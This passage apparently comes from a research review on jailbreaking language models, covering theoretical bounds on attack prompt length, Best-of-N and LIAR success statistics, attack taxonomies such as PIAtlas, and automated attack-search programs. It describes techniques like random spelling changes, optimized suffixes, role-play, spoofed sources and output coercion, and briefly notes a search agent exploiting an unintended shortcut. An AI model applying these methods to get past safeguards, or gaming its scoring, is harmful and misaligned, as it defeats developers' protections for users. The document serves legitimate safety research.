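Wolf and colleagues instead try to prove that successful prompts must exist. They score every sentence for some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and describe a model by the average score of the sentences it produces.

The proof treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. The badly behaved source has weight α, which safety training may have made tiny but not zero. This assumption is mild because a model learns from many kinds of text, which a theorist can always sort into two groups.

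The proof also makes a more demanding assumption, that the two sources stay distinguishable. However much text has come before, a new sentence from the bad source must on average be more probable under that source than under the good one, by a log-ratio of more than β. The bad source must also stay bad after any prompt, with an average score no higher than some negative number γ.

Under these assumptions, some prompt will bring the model's average score to within ε of γ or below it, and the prompt needs no more than this many sentences:

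L = (1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

The argument applies Bayes' rule. The model continues a text in the manner of whichever source is more likely to have produced it. Each sentence typical of the bad source multiplies that source's odds by about e^β, so a few such sentences can overcome very low starting odds.

For models in the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimate log(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. If the values are 20 and 10, and ε is 0.01, the bad source starts with a weight of about two in a billion and the formula gives 2.6, so three sentences are enough. If further training made the bad source a million times rarer, the attacker would need only about 1.4 more sentences. Training could help the attacker if it also made the two sources easier to tell apart. Wolf and colleagues found β to be about five times larger in a safety-trained model than in one without that training,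 but they leave it as a conjecture that training could help the attacker in this way.

A further theorem assumes a limit on how much the log-ratio varies and shows that most prompts sampled from the bad source succeed if they are long enough. This is a stronger result than a proof that one successful prompt exists, which would not show that there are many.

Some defences lengthen the prompt an attacker needs. If a developer puts a block of good instructions before the user's text, the required length grows in proportion to the block's length. In a conversation, each refusal counts as evidence for the good source, so the attacker needs more text to outweigh it. Generating n replies and returning only the best-behaved one helps less, adding just (log n)/β sentences.

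Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to behave badly and sampled prompts from that copy. These prompts made the original model behave badly after about three sentences, close to what the theory predicted. However, they tested agreeableness and opposition to immigration, which are very different from the requests that developers train models hardest to refuse.

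The theorem leaves much open for current models. It covers only the next sentence, but a useful answer to a harmful request may be pages long. It applies to a model with fixed weights and no filters. Nobody has shown that β stays above a fixed value in a modern model. If the two sources became harder to tell apart as the text grew, an attacker would need a longer prompt, possibly one longer than the context window.

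Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, reach a similar conclusion from the design of the network. They prove that, for almost every setting of its weights, a GPT-style network can produce any output from some input, so no training method is likely to prevent it. Their proof treats inputs as lists of real-valued vectors, but a user can only send tokens from a fixed vocabulary. They also stress that such an input may be infeasible to find.

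### Success with repeated attempts

In practice, an attacker wants to know whether more attempts are worth making. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) measured this with about the simplest search possible. A program makes random changes to the surface of a request, such as its capitalisation, and sends the result to the target. If a judge marks the attempt as failed, the program makes new random changes to the original request, up to a limit of N attempts. Failed attempts don't affect later ones. Capitalisation alone gives a request of 60 letters 2^60 versions, about 10^18, so the program won't run out of variants.

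Hughes and colleagues ran the search on 159 harmful requests to models from 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6 percent of them when asked once in plain form. The search raised that to 41 percent within 100 attempts per request and 78 percent within 10,000. With 10,000 attempts, it also succeeded on 89 percent of the requests to GPT-4o and 50 percent of those to Gemini 1.5 Pro. A run on GPT-4o with 100 attempts per request cost $9 and succeeded on half the requests. With 500 attempts, making random changes succeeded on between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as resending the plain text, depending on the model.

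On most models, the results roughly followed a power law:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Here ASR is the share of requests broken within N attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. The two Claude figures imply that b is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts divides −log(ASR) by about 1.9. If that continued, 100,000 attempts would break about 88 percent of the requests and a million would break about 93 percent. For text, curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the results at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. Hughes and colleagues suggest that the search may eventually break any request, but say this needs testing with far more attempts.

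*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) explains where such a curve comes from. If each attempt on a request succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 0.01, this is 63 percent after 100 attempts and over 99 percent after 500. With p at 0.0001, it is 1 percent after 100 attempts and 63 percent after 10,000. The chance that every attempt on a given request fails therefore falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The overall curve rises slowly because some requests in the benchmark have a very small p and take far more attempts to break. The curve can keep rising without any new kind of attack, because repeated attempts of the same kind eventually succeed on harder requests.

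Later studies have refined the forecasts. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) modelled how p varies across requests with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1. From 100 attempts they predicted success at 1,000 with an average error of under two percentage points. They also found that one method did worse than another on the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so a ranking of attacks can depend on the number of attempts. In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the power law. In Biroli's model, which fits data from five small open-weight models, the exponent grows slowly with the number of attempts. A fixed power law would then underestimate success at large numbers of attempts, and the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were too low for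 the most vulnerable models.

All of these formulas assume that every request would eventually be broken, so none of this shows that it would. Under a Beta distribution, for instance, no request has a p of exactly zero. If this search could never break some requests, the true curve would level off below 100 percent, but no finite test could distinguish such a request from one with a very small p. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, ran the same search for 100 attempts on each of 100 requests to open-weight models with no added defences. The search never broke 8 of the requests on Qwen2.5 7B, 11 on Llama 3.1 8B and 38 on Gemma 2 9B.

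Chance also makes successful attacks harder to count. When Hughes and colleagues resent text prompts that had worked, they worked again only about 30 percent of the time. Many prompts logged as failures might therefore work on a second try, and the number counted as successful depends partly on how often someone sends each one.

### The LIAR bounds

LIAR, the method in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), also samples without learning from failure, but it adds fluent text instead of changing the spelling. A small language model writes N suffixes for a harmful request, and the attack succeeds if any of them works. On average across six target models, LIAR succeeded on 33 percent of requests with one suffix, 60 percent with ten and 79 percent with 100. With 100 suffixes, it succeeded on 37 percent of requests to GPT-4.1. These rates may be somewhat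 high, because Beetham and colleagues judged success by matching keywords, and a suffix can steer the request towards something harmless.

They also varied the suffix length. With Vicuna as the target and 100 attempts per request, the success rate was 72 percent for suffixes of 8 tokens, 96 percent for 30 and 93 percent for 64. The small model has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are about 10^38 possible suffixes of 8 tokens, 10^141 of 30 and 10^301 of 64. Lengthening the suffix from 30 to 64 tokens greatly increased the number of possible strings but did not raise the success rate.

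Beetham and colleagues prove a bound on how far LIAR falls short of an ideal attacker:

gap ≤ KL(ρ*, ρ₀) / (N − 1)

Here ρ₀ is the distribution of suffixes that the small model writes, ρ* is the distribution an ideal attacker would use, and KL measures how far apart they are. If KL is 10, the bound is 0.1 with 101 suffixes and 0.01 with 1,001.

Even when the bound is small, a large sample can be much less likely to jailbreak the model than the best possible attack. Suppose that only one suffix in 10^40 works. An ideal attacker would always use it, which makes KL about 92, and with 1,000 suffixes the bound is about 0.09. Yet 1,000 random suffixes would almost certainly all fail. The bound makes more sense as a statement that the best of many samples will rank close to the best that the small model tends to write. If nearly everything it writes fails, the best sample will probably fail too.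 Beetham and colleagues warn that their guarantees depend on theoretical conditions and may not carry over to real systems.

A second bound concerns the target model. Beetham and colleagues imagine an attacker who retrains a safe model to be harmful while keeping it close to the original. They define the model's Safety-Net as the margin by which the result falls short of a fully harmful model. They prove that this margin can't exceed the range, across all possible replies, of the harmful score minus the safe score. This limits how much protection safety training can give but doesn't guarantee any. In their experiments, models with higher estimated margins were generally harder to jailbreak, though Pythia-7B was easy to jailbreak despite a fairly high estimate.

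### Endless attacks in a finite number of families

Even if the supply of successful attacks on a model is endless, the list of attack families could still be short. There are infinitely many whole numbers, but every one of them is either odd or even. In the same way, a search could keep finding new jailbreaks forever, all of them from the same handful of families.

The attacks in these studies appear to fall into a few families. GCG and AmpleGCG both produce unreadable suffixes, so a taxonomy based on how attacks are constructed would put them all in one family, including the thousands of successes that GCG found for a single request. Liao and Sun call their suffixes diverse based on edit distance, the number of small changes needed to turn one string into another, but two strings of random letters would also score as very diverse. The text variants in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* are all disguised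 spellings, and the prompts in the proof by Wolf and colleagues are all passages typical of a badly behaved source. Evidence for the first premise, about the supply of attacks, therefore does little to support the second, about attacks that no finite list covers.

But it is also too easy to produce a complete finite list. We can sort prompts by whether they have an odd or even number of characters, or into "role-play" and "everything else", and every future attack will fit either scheme. The second premise is therefore false if taken literally. A real model also accepts only finitely many inputs, so the number of non-overlapping families could never be infinite. To be worth defending, the premise has to mean that no manageable list of *informative* families covers enough of the attacks.

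A family of attacks is informative if a tester can use it to predict something about its members beyond the feature that defines it. If 10 percent of all attempts on a model succeed, prompts with odd and even numbers of characters would probably both succeed about 10 percent of the time, so sorting them this way would be useless. If one family succeeded 19 percent of the time and another 1 percent, the tester would know which one to focus on. Such differences should also hold for attacks that nobody had seen when the families were defined.

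Besides predicting success, the rules for classifying attacks have to work on an attack's text before a tester runs it, as they do in the benchmark methodology of Maple and colleagues. Dividing attacks into those that succeed and those that fail predicts success perfectly, but the tester has to run an attack to know which group it belongs to.

The number of families matters too. Smaller families often predict better, but a taxonomy that gives every attack its own family is just a log of attacks. Sometimes splitting a family doesn't help. Hughes and colleagues asked the target models to describe the successful and failed random variants, and the models identified no difference between the two groups. If there is no visible difference, subfamilies based on how the text looks would not predict which variants succeed.

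A developer who repairs one family of attacks at a time needs each repair to stop the family's unknown members as well as the known ones. This is difficult because an attacker can drop any feature that an attack doesn't need. For example, a filter can catch unreadable suffixes by looking for improbable text, but the improbability is a by-product of the search that produced them. Liao and Sun could make their prompts look less improbable and evade such a filter on most requests. For a repair to last, the family has to be defined by something that its attacks cannot do without.

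## Where existing taxonomies place machine-found attacks

Existing taxonomies define their families by quite different features, and automated attacks make the differences easy to see. For example, GCG might find an optimized suffix, an unreadable string that it adds to a plainly worded request and that looks unlike anything a person would type. PAIR's attacker model might, after a few failed drafts, write the play about the forgetful wizard, which any Gandalf player could also have sent.

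### Four ways to sort the same two attacks

*JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 attack methods and sorts them into six categories, mostly by how each method produces its prompts. Sorting this way separates prompts that people designed from prompts that a program optimized, so the suffix and the play both count as automated. The same play would count as human-designed if a player had typed it word for word. The obfuscation category is an exception because it describes the text itself.

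*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) sorts attacks by mechanism, meaning how a prompt gets past a model's safeguards. It has seven families: impersonation and fiction, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict, and data poisoning. (Data poisoning here means planting misleading content earlier in a conversation, not in training data.) The play belongs to the impersonation and fiction family. The suffix doesn't clearly fit any family, though obfuscation is the closest. The paper focuses on readable, human-written prompts and treats "Automatic Attacks" as a separate dimension, so the play can count as both fiction and an automatic attack.

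Maple and colleagues also sort by mechanism, but their MLCommons taxonomy (version 0.7) assigns each prompt to only one of its 17 leaves. Its four families are perturbation, which changes the wording or spelling but keeps the meaning; encoding abuse, which puts the request into a code or a rigid format; overt carriers, which openly tell the model to drop its rules or adopt a persona; and composition and ordering, which depends on how the parts of a prompt fit together. The suffix goes under perturbation, in a leaf called "adversarial triggers". The play fits best under composition, in a leaf for harmful requests inside a harmless wrapper, but an annotator could also argue for persona role-play. Maple and colleagues tell annotators to go by the dominant mechanism, and they leave prompts that mix several mechanisms, with none clearly dominant, for a future version.

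PIAtlas, the taxonomy Damianakis and Psounis released in October 2026, sorts attacks only by how their text is built. It classes the suffix as a "non-semantic sequence", a kind of obfuscation, and the play as a story, a kind of scenario framing.

| Taxonomy | Optimized suffix | Play by an attacker model | Same play by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Automated | Automated | Human-designed |
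| Giarrusso and colleagues | Automatic; nearest family is obfuscation | Automatic; impersonation and fiction | Impersonation and fiction |
| Maple and colleagues | Perturbation | Composition and ordering | Composition and ordering |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Obfuscation | Scenario framing | Scenario framing |

### Whether the search method should count

It is useful to record how an attacker found a prompt because the search method determines what access and how many queries the attacker needs, and may also predict success. Giarrusso and colleagues had 48 students on a master's course in Rome attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian-English model, for two hours each, and labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations by hand. Automatic attacks had the highest success rate of any group, at 23.5 percent (12 of 51 conversations).

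That is thin evidence, because with only 51 conversations the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 14 to 37 percent. Minerva-7B is also a weak target by current standards. The students worked on nine tasks, such as getting the model to make biased statements or reveal a hidden word, and a group's success rate may partly reflect which tasks it included.

Defining a family by search method is a problem because the method isn't visible in the text. Maple and colleagues want membership to depend only on observable properties of the prompt, but their perturbation family breaks this rule. It separates edits made by hand for one request from edits that an automated pipeline or a long probing campaign produced for reuse. The same paraphrase could therefore belong to either of two leaves, and an annotator with only the prompt could not tell which.

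Their composition family also includes search, in the form of algorithmic procedures that repeatedly refine a prompt's structure. Damianakis and Psounis, who went through the MLCommons tree entry by entry, also list an entry called "jailbreak prompt optimization & search". Read literally, that entry could also cover the wizard play, only because PAIR generated it.

A much larger taxonomy has the same overlap. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) draws 507 leaves from 932 security studies and arranges them in a grid of four targets by six techniques. Optimized suffixes belong in the obfuscation column, but the underlying list also has entries for gradient-based methods and for language models used as attackers. An analyst who estimated the number of attack families by counting leaves would count some attacks twice, once for their text and once for the method that produced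 them.

A taxonomy with a category for automated attacks makes every machine-found prompt look different from human ones by definition. Damianakis and Psounis avoid this problem by leaving the search method out of their taxonomy. They also leave out the attacker's goal and the delivery, which includes how an attacker spreads the text over several turns. Any of these can be recorded in a separate field.

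### Six parts of an attack

PIAtlas began with a question about models rather than a collection of attacks. Suppose the attacker's request stays the same. What else in the text could the attacker change to make the model comply? Damianakis and Psounis describe a model's handling of an instruction as six decisions, each of which depends on a different part of the text. They offer this as a simplified account of behaviour and make no claim that a network contains six such steps. Each part gives one class, and Gandalf can illustrate all six:

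- **Instruction manipulation** changes the instruction itself. A player asks outright for the password, or declares that the earlier rule no longer applies.
- **Structural spoofing** changes the apparent source. A player formats a message so that it seems to come from the developer.
- **Obfuscation** changes how easily an inspector can read the text. A player writes the request in a cipher or another language.
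- **Social engineering** changes the reason to comply. A player claims to be the game's administrator, or pleads an emergency.
- **Scenario framing** changes the situation. A player asks for the wizard play.
- **Output coercion** changes the form of the response. A player dictates how the reply must begin.

This scheme splits up the "encoding" family that seemed natural for Gandalf. Writing the request in French counts as obfuscation, while asking in plain English for the password spelled backwards counts as output coercion, because it hides nothing in the request and changes only the form of the answer. A filter on incoming text might catch the first, but a defender would probably have to check the reply to catch the second.

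The six classes contain 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques. Each class is divided by a single criterion, such as the principle of persuasion for social engineering. Annotators label short stretches of text rather than whole prompts, so a single attack can have several labels. They decode any hidden text first and consider instruction manipulation last. Every injection gives some instruction, so a text that fits no other label still receives that one.

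PIAtlas covers prompt injection, and Damianakis and Psounis exclude dedicated jailbreak benchmarks because a bare harmful request has no developer or user instruction to override. They do keep constructions that came from jailbreak research, such as personas and optimized suffixes, when these also appear in injections. Their frequency figures may not carry over to jailbreaks. In one of their sources, Agent-SafetyBench, 20 of the 24 labelled templates are jailbreaks rather than injections. Scenario framing appears in 67 percent of that source and output coercion in 71 percent, compared with 14 and 8 percent across all the benchmarks. The source is tiny, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a survey of jailbreaks would find different frequencies.

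### Looking for a seventh class

Damianakis and Psounis call the number six a heuristic, based on current understanding of how models respond to text. They would add a class if a candidate met four conditions:

1. It works through a part of the text that no existing class covers.
2. Nobody can describe it as a technique of an existing class without changing how it works.
3. It recurs in at least three independent public sources or disclosed incidents.
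4. It calls for a different kind of defence from the existing classes.

A candidate that fails either of the first two becomes a technique or sub-technique. They would also merge two classes if models turned out to process both parts in one decision, or if one class could describe all of the other's techniques.

To test the six classes, they collected 1,488 categories from 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes, and found none that required a seventh class. They matched 779 categories to at least one of the six and judged that the other 709 described something other than how an attack is constructed, such as the attacker's goal or type of access.

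This result is useful because the earlier schemes come from many groups with different purposes. It shows that researchers have not yet named a construction that clearly falls outside the six. It is much weaker evidence about attacks that nobody has named. The 44 schemes draw on an overlapping literature and often describe the same well-known tricks, so they are not 44 independent tests. Damianakis and Psounis also did the matching themselves and sometimes had to settle for the closest fit.

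The scope rules also removed nearly half of the categories, which concerned goals, delivery, search or another excluded feature. Damianakis and Psounis can often divide a newly proposed attack into a part that fits their scheme and a part that these rules exclude. For example, they treat gradual escalation over a conversation as an appeal to commitment, which is social engineering, plus a turn structure, which counts as delivery. This is reasonable if the turn structure is only a way to deliver the appeal, but if the attack works because of its turn structure, the scheme excludes the most important part.

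The third condition creates a particular difficulty for automated search. If a program found a hundred new mechanisms, but each worked on only one model and never appeared in public again, none would qualify as a class. The rule is sensible because a shared vocabulary would be unusable if every one-off attack became a class, but it also means that the list of classes can be stable while many ways to attack a model are missing from it.

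Maple and colleagues keep the meanings of the upper levels of their taxonomy tree fixed and add leaves for new attacks, so that results from different years remain comparable. If an attack fits nowhere, they look for other examples that use the same trick before creating a branch. They stop revising once every attack they have collected fits exactly one leaf and another round of checking changes nothing. The taxonomy is then complete for that collection, but MLCommons expects to revise the structure as new attacks appear.

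### How techniques combine

Even if the list of techniques were complete, attackers could combine 34 techniques in about 17 billion (2^34) ways, since each can be present or absent. Damianakis and Psounis labelled 4,663 templates from 13 benchmarks and found only 631 distinct sets of classes and techniques. The median template had two classes and three techniques, and none had all six classes. They conclude that real attacks use a small number of combinations.

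Comparing 631 sets with 17 billion possible ones makes the variety look smaller than it is. A collection of 4,663 templates can't contain more than 4,663 sets, whatever attackers are capable of. Most of the 17 billion sets also contain a dozen or more techniques, and a prompt that combined so many would be very strange. Only 6,579 possible sets have three techniques or fewer, and 631 is sizeable by comparison.

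The benchmarks also contain a lot of repetition. One of them supplies 2,000 of the templates by combining 400 tool names with five wrappers, so those templates should add only a handful of distinct technique sets. The remaining 2,663 would then contain roughly one distinct set for every four templates. Of the 63 possible combinations of classes, 41 appeared. A defender could work through all 63 one by one, but there are already many technique sets, and the total doesn't show whether more templates would keep adding new ones.

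Labelling errors, on the other hand, could make the count too high. Claude Opus 5.5 assigned the labels and quoted the words that supported each one. Damianakis, the first author, labelled 300 templates without seeing the model's answers. The two agreed very well on classes, but they gave exactly the same set of techniques to only 56 percent of those templates, so some of the 631 sets may be mistakes rather than combinations that anyone used. No second person labelled the sample, so it is unclear how well two people would agree.

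### Attackers facing a live defence

Benchmark designers choose their templates in advance, while attackers facing a defence can see what fails and try something else. Damianakis and Psounis compared the benchmark templates with a random sample of 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a public competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant. The defences included classifiers meant to detect malicious prompts and a language model used as a judge. The table gives the percentage of templates in which each class appeared.

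| Class | Benchmarks | Competition |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | 99 | 99 |
| Structural spoofing | 35 | 76 |
| Obfuscation | 5 | 69 |
| Social engineering | 29 | 67 |
| Scenario framing | 14 | 4 |
| Output coercion | 8 | 12 |

The competitors relied much more on faking the source of a message, disguising its text and giving the model reasons to comply. Correcting for labelling errors lowers the competition figures to 63 percent for obfuscation and 59 percent for social engineering, but the pattern remains.

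Competition templates also combined more classes. About 77 percent of benchmark templates used one or two, compared with 23 percent of competition templates. The claim that attacks are simple combinations therefore describes the benchmarks better than the attempts of people trying to get past a defence. A defender who tested only single classes or common pairs would miss most of what these competitors sent.

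The figures record what people tried, and only 1.4 percent of the distinct competition entries achieved their objective. The sample also over-represents entries that at least got the assistant to use its email function, and it comes from one competition with one kind of application. Damianakis and Psounis pooled results from different levels of defence, so the figures can't show which defence pushed attackers towards which class. They also don't show what GCG or TAP would find in the same setting, since the competitors were mainly people working by hand.

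Existing taxonomies cover machine-found attacks poorly. Damianakis and Psounis compared 29 earlier schemes in detail and found that only eight had a category for structural spoofing, which appeared in three out of four competition templates. Four benchmarks that researchers often use to test defences for AI agents each contain two to four of the six classes, and none contains scenario framing. A good score on one of these benchmarks is little evidence of how well a defence handles the missing classes.

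Attacks on real products look simpler. Damianakis and Psounis examined 13 disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026, and none needed more than three classes. In many of them, the attacker wrote a fairly plain instruction but delivered it cleverly, for instance by placing it where the model would read it and a human reviewer would not. A complete list of constructions would have done little to prevent these attacks.

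### What the classes predict

In one test of how informative their labels are, Damianakis and Psounis checked whether attacks with the same labels are also similar when a program compares them without using the labels. They used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar lists, and prompted it to represent rhetorical strategy rather than topic. A second program then grouped the 4,663 templates into 33 clusters.

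The clusters agreed with the labels at 0.51, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 a perfect match. Without the instruction about strategy, agreement was 0.36. Grouping the templates by benchmark gave 0.40, because each benchmark tends to reuse a few techniques. The labels therefore capture some structure that a program can recover from text.

However, much of that structure is specific to individual benchmarks. Within a benchmark, two templates with the same technique set shared a cluster 48 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for templates with different sets. Across benchmarks, templates with the same set shared a cluster 0.2 percent of the time, compared with 4.8 percent for random pairs. Each benchmark's writing style affected the clustering more than shared techniques did. A filter trained on one benchmark's examples of a technique might fail on another's for the same reason,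 though Damianakis and Psounis did not test filters.

They have also not yet tested whether the taxonomy speeds up a search. They suggest that a red team could pick a class, vary an attack within it and then try combining it with others. A fair comparison with an unguided search would show whether the class boundaries help find attacks.

### A class for meaningless strings

A sceptic could object that PIAtlas needs no seventh class only because two of its six classes are catch-alls. Readable text that passes no other test counts as instruction manipulation, and an unreadable string counts as a non-semantic sequence, so these two classes could absorb nearly any prompt a search might produce. The success of the six classes would then reflect the sorting rules rather than the attacks.

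The non-semantic sequence is the harder of the two to justify as obfuscation. Obfuscation is supposed to make an instruction hard for an inspector to read while the model still understands it. GCG adds a suffix but leaves the harmful request before it in plain words that any filter can check.

Damianakis and Psounis explain GCG more fully by saying that the optimizer searches for a meaningless string that forces the model to begin by agreeing. This explanation adds output coercion to obfuscation, and it fits what GCG's loss rewards. But it depends on knowing how the search worked, which the taxonomy leaves out. An annotator who saw only the string could not tell whether it forces an agreeable opening, interferes with refusal in some other way or does nothing, so a suffix that works and one that fails would get the same label.

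So the label doesn't explain why a suffix works, but it predicts that the suffix will tend to transfer less well than a fluent prompt and that a filter for improbable text may catch it. The prediction about filters follows almost directly from calling the string meaningless. The label is a poor guide to whether a suffix will succeed, since Liao and Sun's search found thousands of working suffixes for some requests and none for most.

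The wider class, obfuscation, is even less useful for predicting which defense will work. It includes ciphers, translations, unusual spellings and long filler as well as meaningless strings. Decoding ciphers does nothing against an optimized suffix, and a filter for improbable text may let a fluent translation through. A defender would have to work with PIAtlas's 34 techniques rather than its six classes.

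The objection also affects what evidence could refute the taxonomy. Damianakis and Psounis call its coverage a falsifiable hypothesis, and a readable attack that worked through some seventh part of the text would refute it. But they classify optimized strings by appearance, so an unreadable suffix that worked in an entirely new way would get the same label as other meaningless strings and would not refute the hypothesis. Only experiments on the model itself could show that two such strings work differently, and those experiments would test what causes the attacks to work, not how they are constructed.

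Maple and colleagues forbid catch-all categories, but their leaf for adversarial triggers covers anything produced by a systematic search over suffixes, prefixes or instruction fragments. They also exclude prompts without a dominant mechanism, so their taxonomy can classify everything in its scope and still leave attackers many options outside it.

The problem is small so far in the PIAtlas data. Obfuscation of every kind appears in only 252 of the 4,663 benchmark templates, so meaningless strings account for at most about 5 percent. But public competitions supplied roughly 94 percent of the larger collection behind PIAtlas, and people wrote most of those entries. In a collection of GCG's output, nearly every attack would fall under obfuscation. The good fit between attacks and classes therefore comes mainly from attacks that people could think of and read.

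## Whether automated attackers find new families or recombine known ones

Automated search produces new attack texts all the time, but the second premise of the argument against finite lists needs more than that. It needs enough successful attacks that no manageable list of informative families covers. Whether machines supply them depends on what counts as new, and it helps to separate three grades of novelty:

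- A new instance is a fresh text that uses a known technique in a known way. If Gandalf players have already asked for the password with dashes between the letters, a player who asks for stars has written a new instance.
- A new combination joins techniques that people already knew separately. The forgetful wizard could read the password aloud backwards, which puts a disguised spelling inside a story.
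- A new technique works in a way that no existing class describes. If every earlier player had either asked outright or told a story, the first request for a backwards spelling would have been one.

Only a new technique shows that a list is incomplete, but a new combination of listed techniques can still succeed unexpectedly. Suppose a model refuses requests framed as stories and requests with disguised spellings, but complies when a story contains a disguised spelling. A tester who knew only how often each technique succeeds alone would not have predicted this, so the list is complete but less informative than it looked. There are also many combinations. Damianakis and Psounis counted 631 sets of classes and techniques in their benchmarks, and six classes were enough to cover them all.

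The novelty grade also depends on which list of known attacks the judge uses. An attack missing from the attacking program's own list can already be described in the literature.

### New search algorithms

In *Claudini*, researchers automated the design of the search algorithm itself. They gave a coding agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, 33 published white-box methods and the results of each. Most of the methods were descendants of GCG. The agent also had a script that scored new methods under a fixed compute budget. It read the results, wrote a new search algorithm, ran it, checked the score and started again. A run lasted about 100 rounds, and people could step in if the agent got stuck or began to cheat.

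In one experiment, the agent wrote algorithms to make three small open models output random ten-token strings, a task with no harmful requests. The researchers then used the best algorithm for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist such attacks. The algorithm succeeded on all 50 test cases, while the best earlier method succeeded on 82 percent, even after an automatic tuner had optimized its settings. In another experiment, on an open-weight safety filter, the best agent-written algorithm succeeded on 80 percent of unseen harmful requests, compared with 48 percent for the best earlier method.

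To test how much the agents relied on earlier work, the researchers repeated the random-string task with only GCG in the library. Opus 4.6 reached a best loss of 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had all 33 methods (lower is better). For GPT-5.5, the figures were 6.03 and 1.06. The agents could still use the internet, and Opus 4.6 found and adopted another published method there, so the comparison probably understates how much the agents depended on human ideas.

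The researchers also traced where each algorithm's parts came from. Most of the progress came from merging pieces of published methods and tuning their settings. The few new ideas mostly concerned what to do when a search stalls, such as changing some tokens at random and continuing from there. One of these, iterated local search, was new to this kind of attack, but optimization specialists had described it by 2003.

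The researchers suspect that their set-up explains some of this. An agent had to run a complete attack to learn anything about an idea, whereas a person can test part of an idea, see how it fails and change direction. They therefore treat the results as a lower bound on what such agents can do. Results also varied widely between agents. Kimi K2.6 did about as well as Opus 4.6, while GLM-5.1 failed to beat the best tuned baseline, so newer models may well do better with the same tools.

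GPT-5.5 did find one shortcut that the researchers had not intended. The input could be longer than the target string, so the search could start from an input that contained the target. The researchers excluded this shortcut from the main comparison because it lowered the loss without improving the search. That was reasonable, but it shows that the researchers still decided which kind of novelty counted.

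The new algorithms did not produce a new attack family. Every method in these experiments outputs a short string of optimized tokens, and nearly all of the results would fall under "non-semantic sequence" in PIAtlas. A better algorithm finds working strings where earlier ones failed, which supports the first premise, about supply, but is not evidence for or against the second. Testing the second premise requires programs that can write any kind of text and that record which strategies they used.

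### Programs that build their own lists of strategies

*AutoDAN-Turbo* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that starts with an empty library of strategies. An attacker model writes prompts, and a scorer model rates the target's replies. When one prompt scores higher than another, a summarizer model compares the two, names whatever seems to have made the difference and writes a short definition. The program adds this strategy to the library. Later, when the target gives a similar reply, the program retrieves the strategies that helped before and asks the attacker model to use or combine them.

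AutoDAN-Turbo worked well on the models of the time, with an average success rate of 57.7 percent across eight targets and 400 harmful requests. TAP reached 26.0 percent, and Rainbow Teaming, which uses eight strategies that people chose in advance, reached 33.1 percent. A program can evidently build a useful set of strategies without a person supplying it.

It is much less clear that the repertoire contained anything new. The summarizer received the library's existing entries and instructions not to duplicate them, so "new" meant only that the library lacked the strategy. Even role-play would have counted as a discovery the first time it raised a score. The strategy that Liu and colleagues present as their main example is at most a new combination of an expert's endorsement and testimonials from ordinary users. Advertisers have long used both, and earlier jailbreak research had already tried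 40 persuasion schemes that people had identified.

The size of the library also depended heavily on which models did the writing and naming. It held 21 strategies with Llama-2-7B-Chat in that role, 56 with Llama-3-70B and 73 with Gemma-7B. Gemma-7B's library was larger than Llama-3-70B's but no more effective, with an average success rate of 56.4 percent compared with 57.7 percent. Liu and colleagues also started from the library of 21 and let it grow against seven different targets. It stayed at 21 against every target with the original attacker model, but grew to between 23 and 35 with six other attacker models. If the count measured how many ways there are to attack a model, it should have varied more with the target than with the attacker.

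The program also stopped finding new strategies. Liu and colleagues let it run until 3,000 iterations had passed without one, then added seven human-designed strategies, including some that hide the request in a cipher or draw words with typed characters, from published papers. The library grew by 12 to 14 entries, and success rates rose by 4 to 8 percentage points. If all seven additions entered the library, the program must have contributed another five to seven. Liu and colleagues think the strategies already in the library gave the program more to combine with the new ones.

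A program might stop exploring if its target never changes, because once it has found an attack that works, it has little to gain from looking further. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models*, therefore set an attacker and a defender against each other. They used GPT-4o to extract strategies from ten jailbreak papers and gave these to the Meta-Attacker, an open reasoning model. The Meta-Attacker applied them to harmful requests, analysed its failures and proposed revised or new strategies, and the researchers fine-tuned it on its successes. They then trained the Defender to refuse the prompts that had worked, and repeated the cycle.

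Wang and colleagues ran two cycles. With eight attempts per request, the Meta-Attacker from the first cycle succeeded on 73 percent of requests to the original Defender. By the end, the Defender had reduced the Meta-Attacker's success rate to 7 percent.

The successful strategies changed considerably between cycles. Fiction and role-play fell from about a quarter of them to less than 5 percent after the Defender's training, while neutral technical language (24 percent) and indirect or hypothetical questions (22 percent) became the most common. Similar approaches were already common at the start, when technical or academic framing made up about 20 percent and indirect or metaphorical language about 15 percent. Most of the change looks like a shift from a family that no longer worked to others the attacker already used.

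One strategy from the second cycle surprised Wang and colleagues. It approached the goal through a series of indirect technical questions, much like a known type of multi-turn attack that none of the ten papers described. The strategy was therefore new relative to those papers but not to the field, and the model may have read about such attacks in its training data. The example shows defenders that an attacker model will not stay within the strategies someone gives it, but it doesn't show that the model can go beyond the strategies people know.

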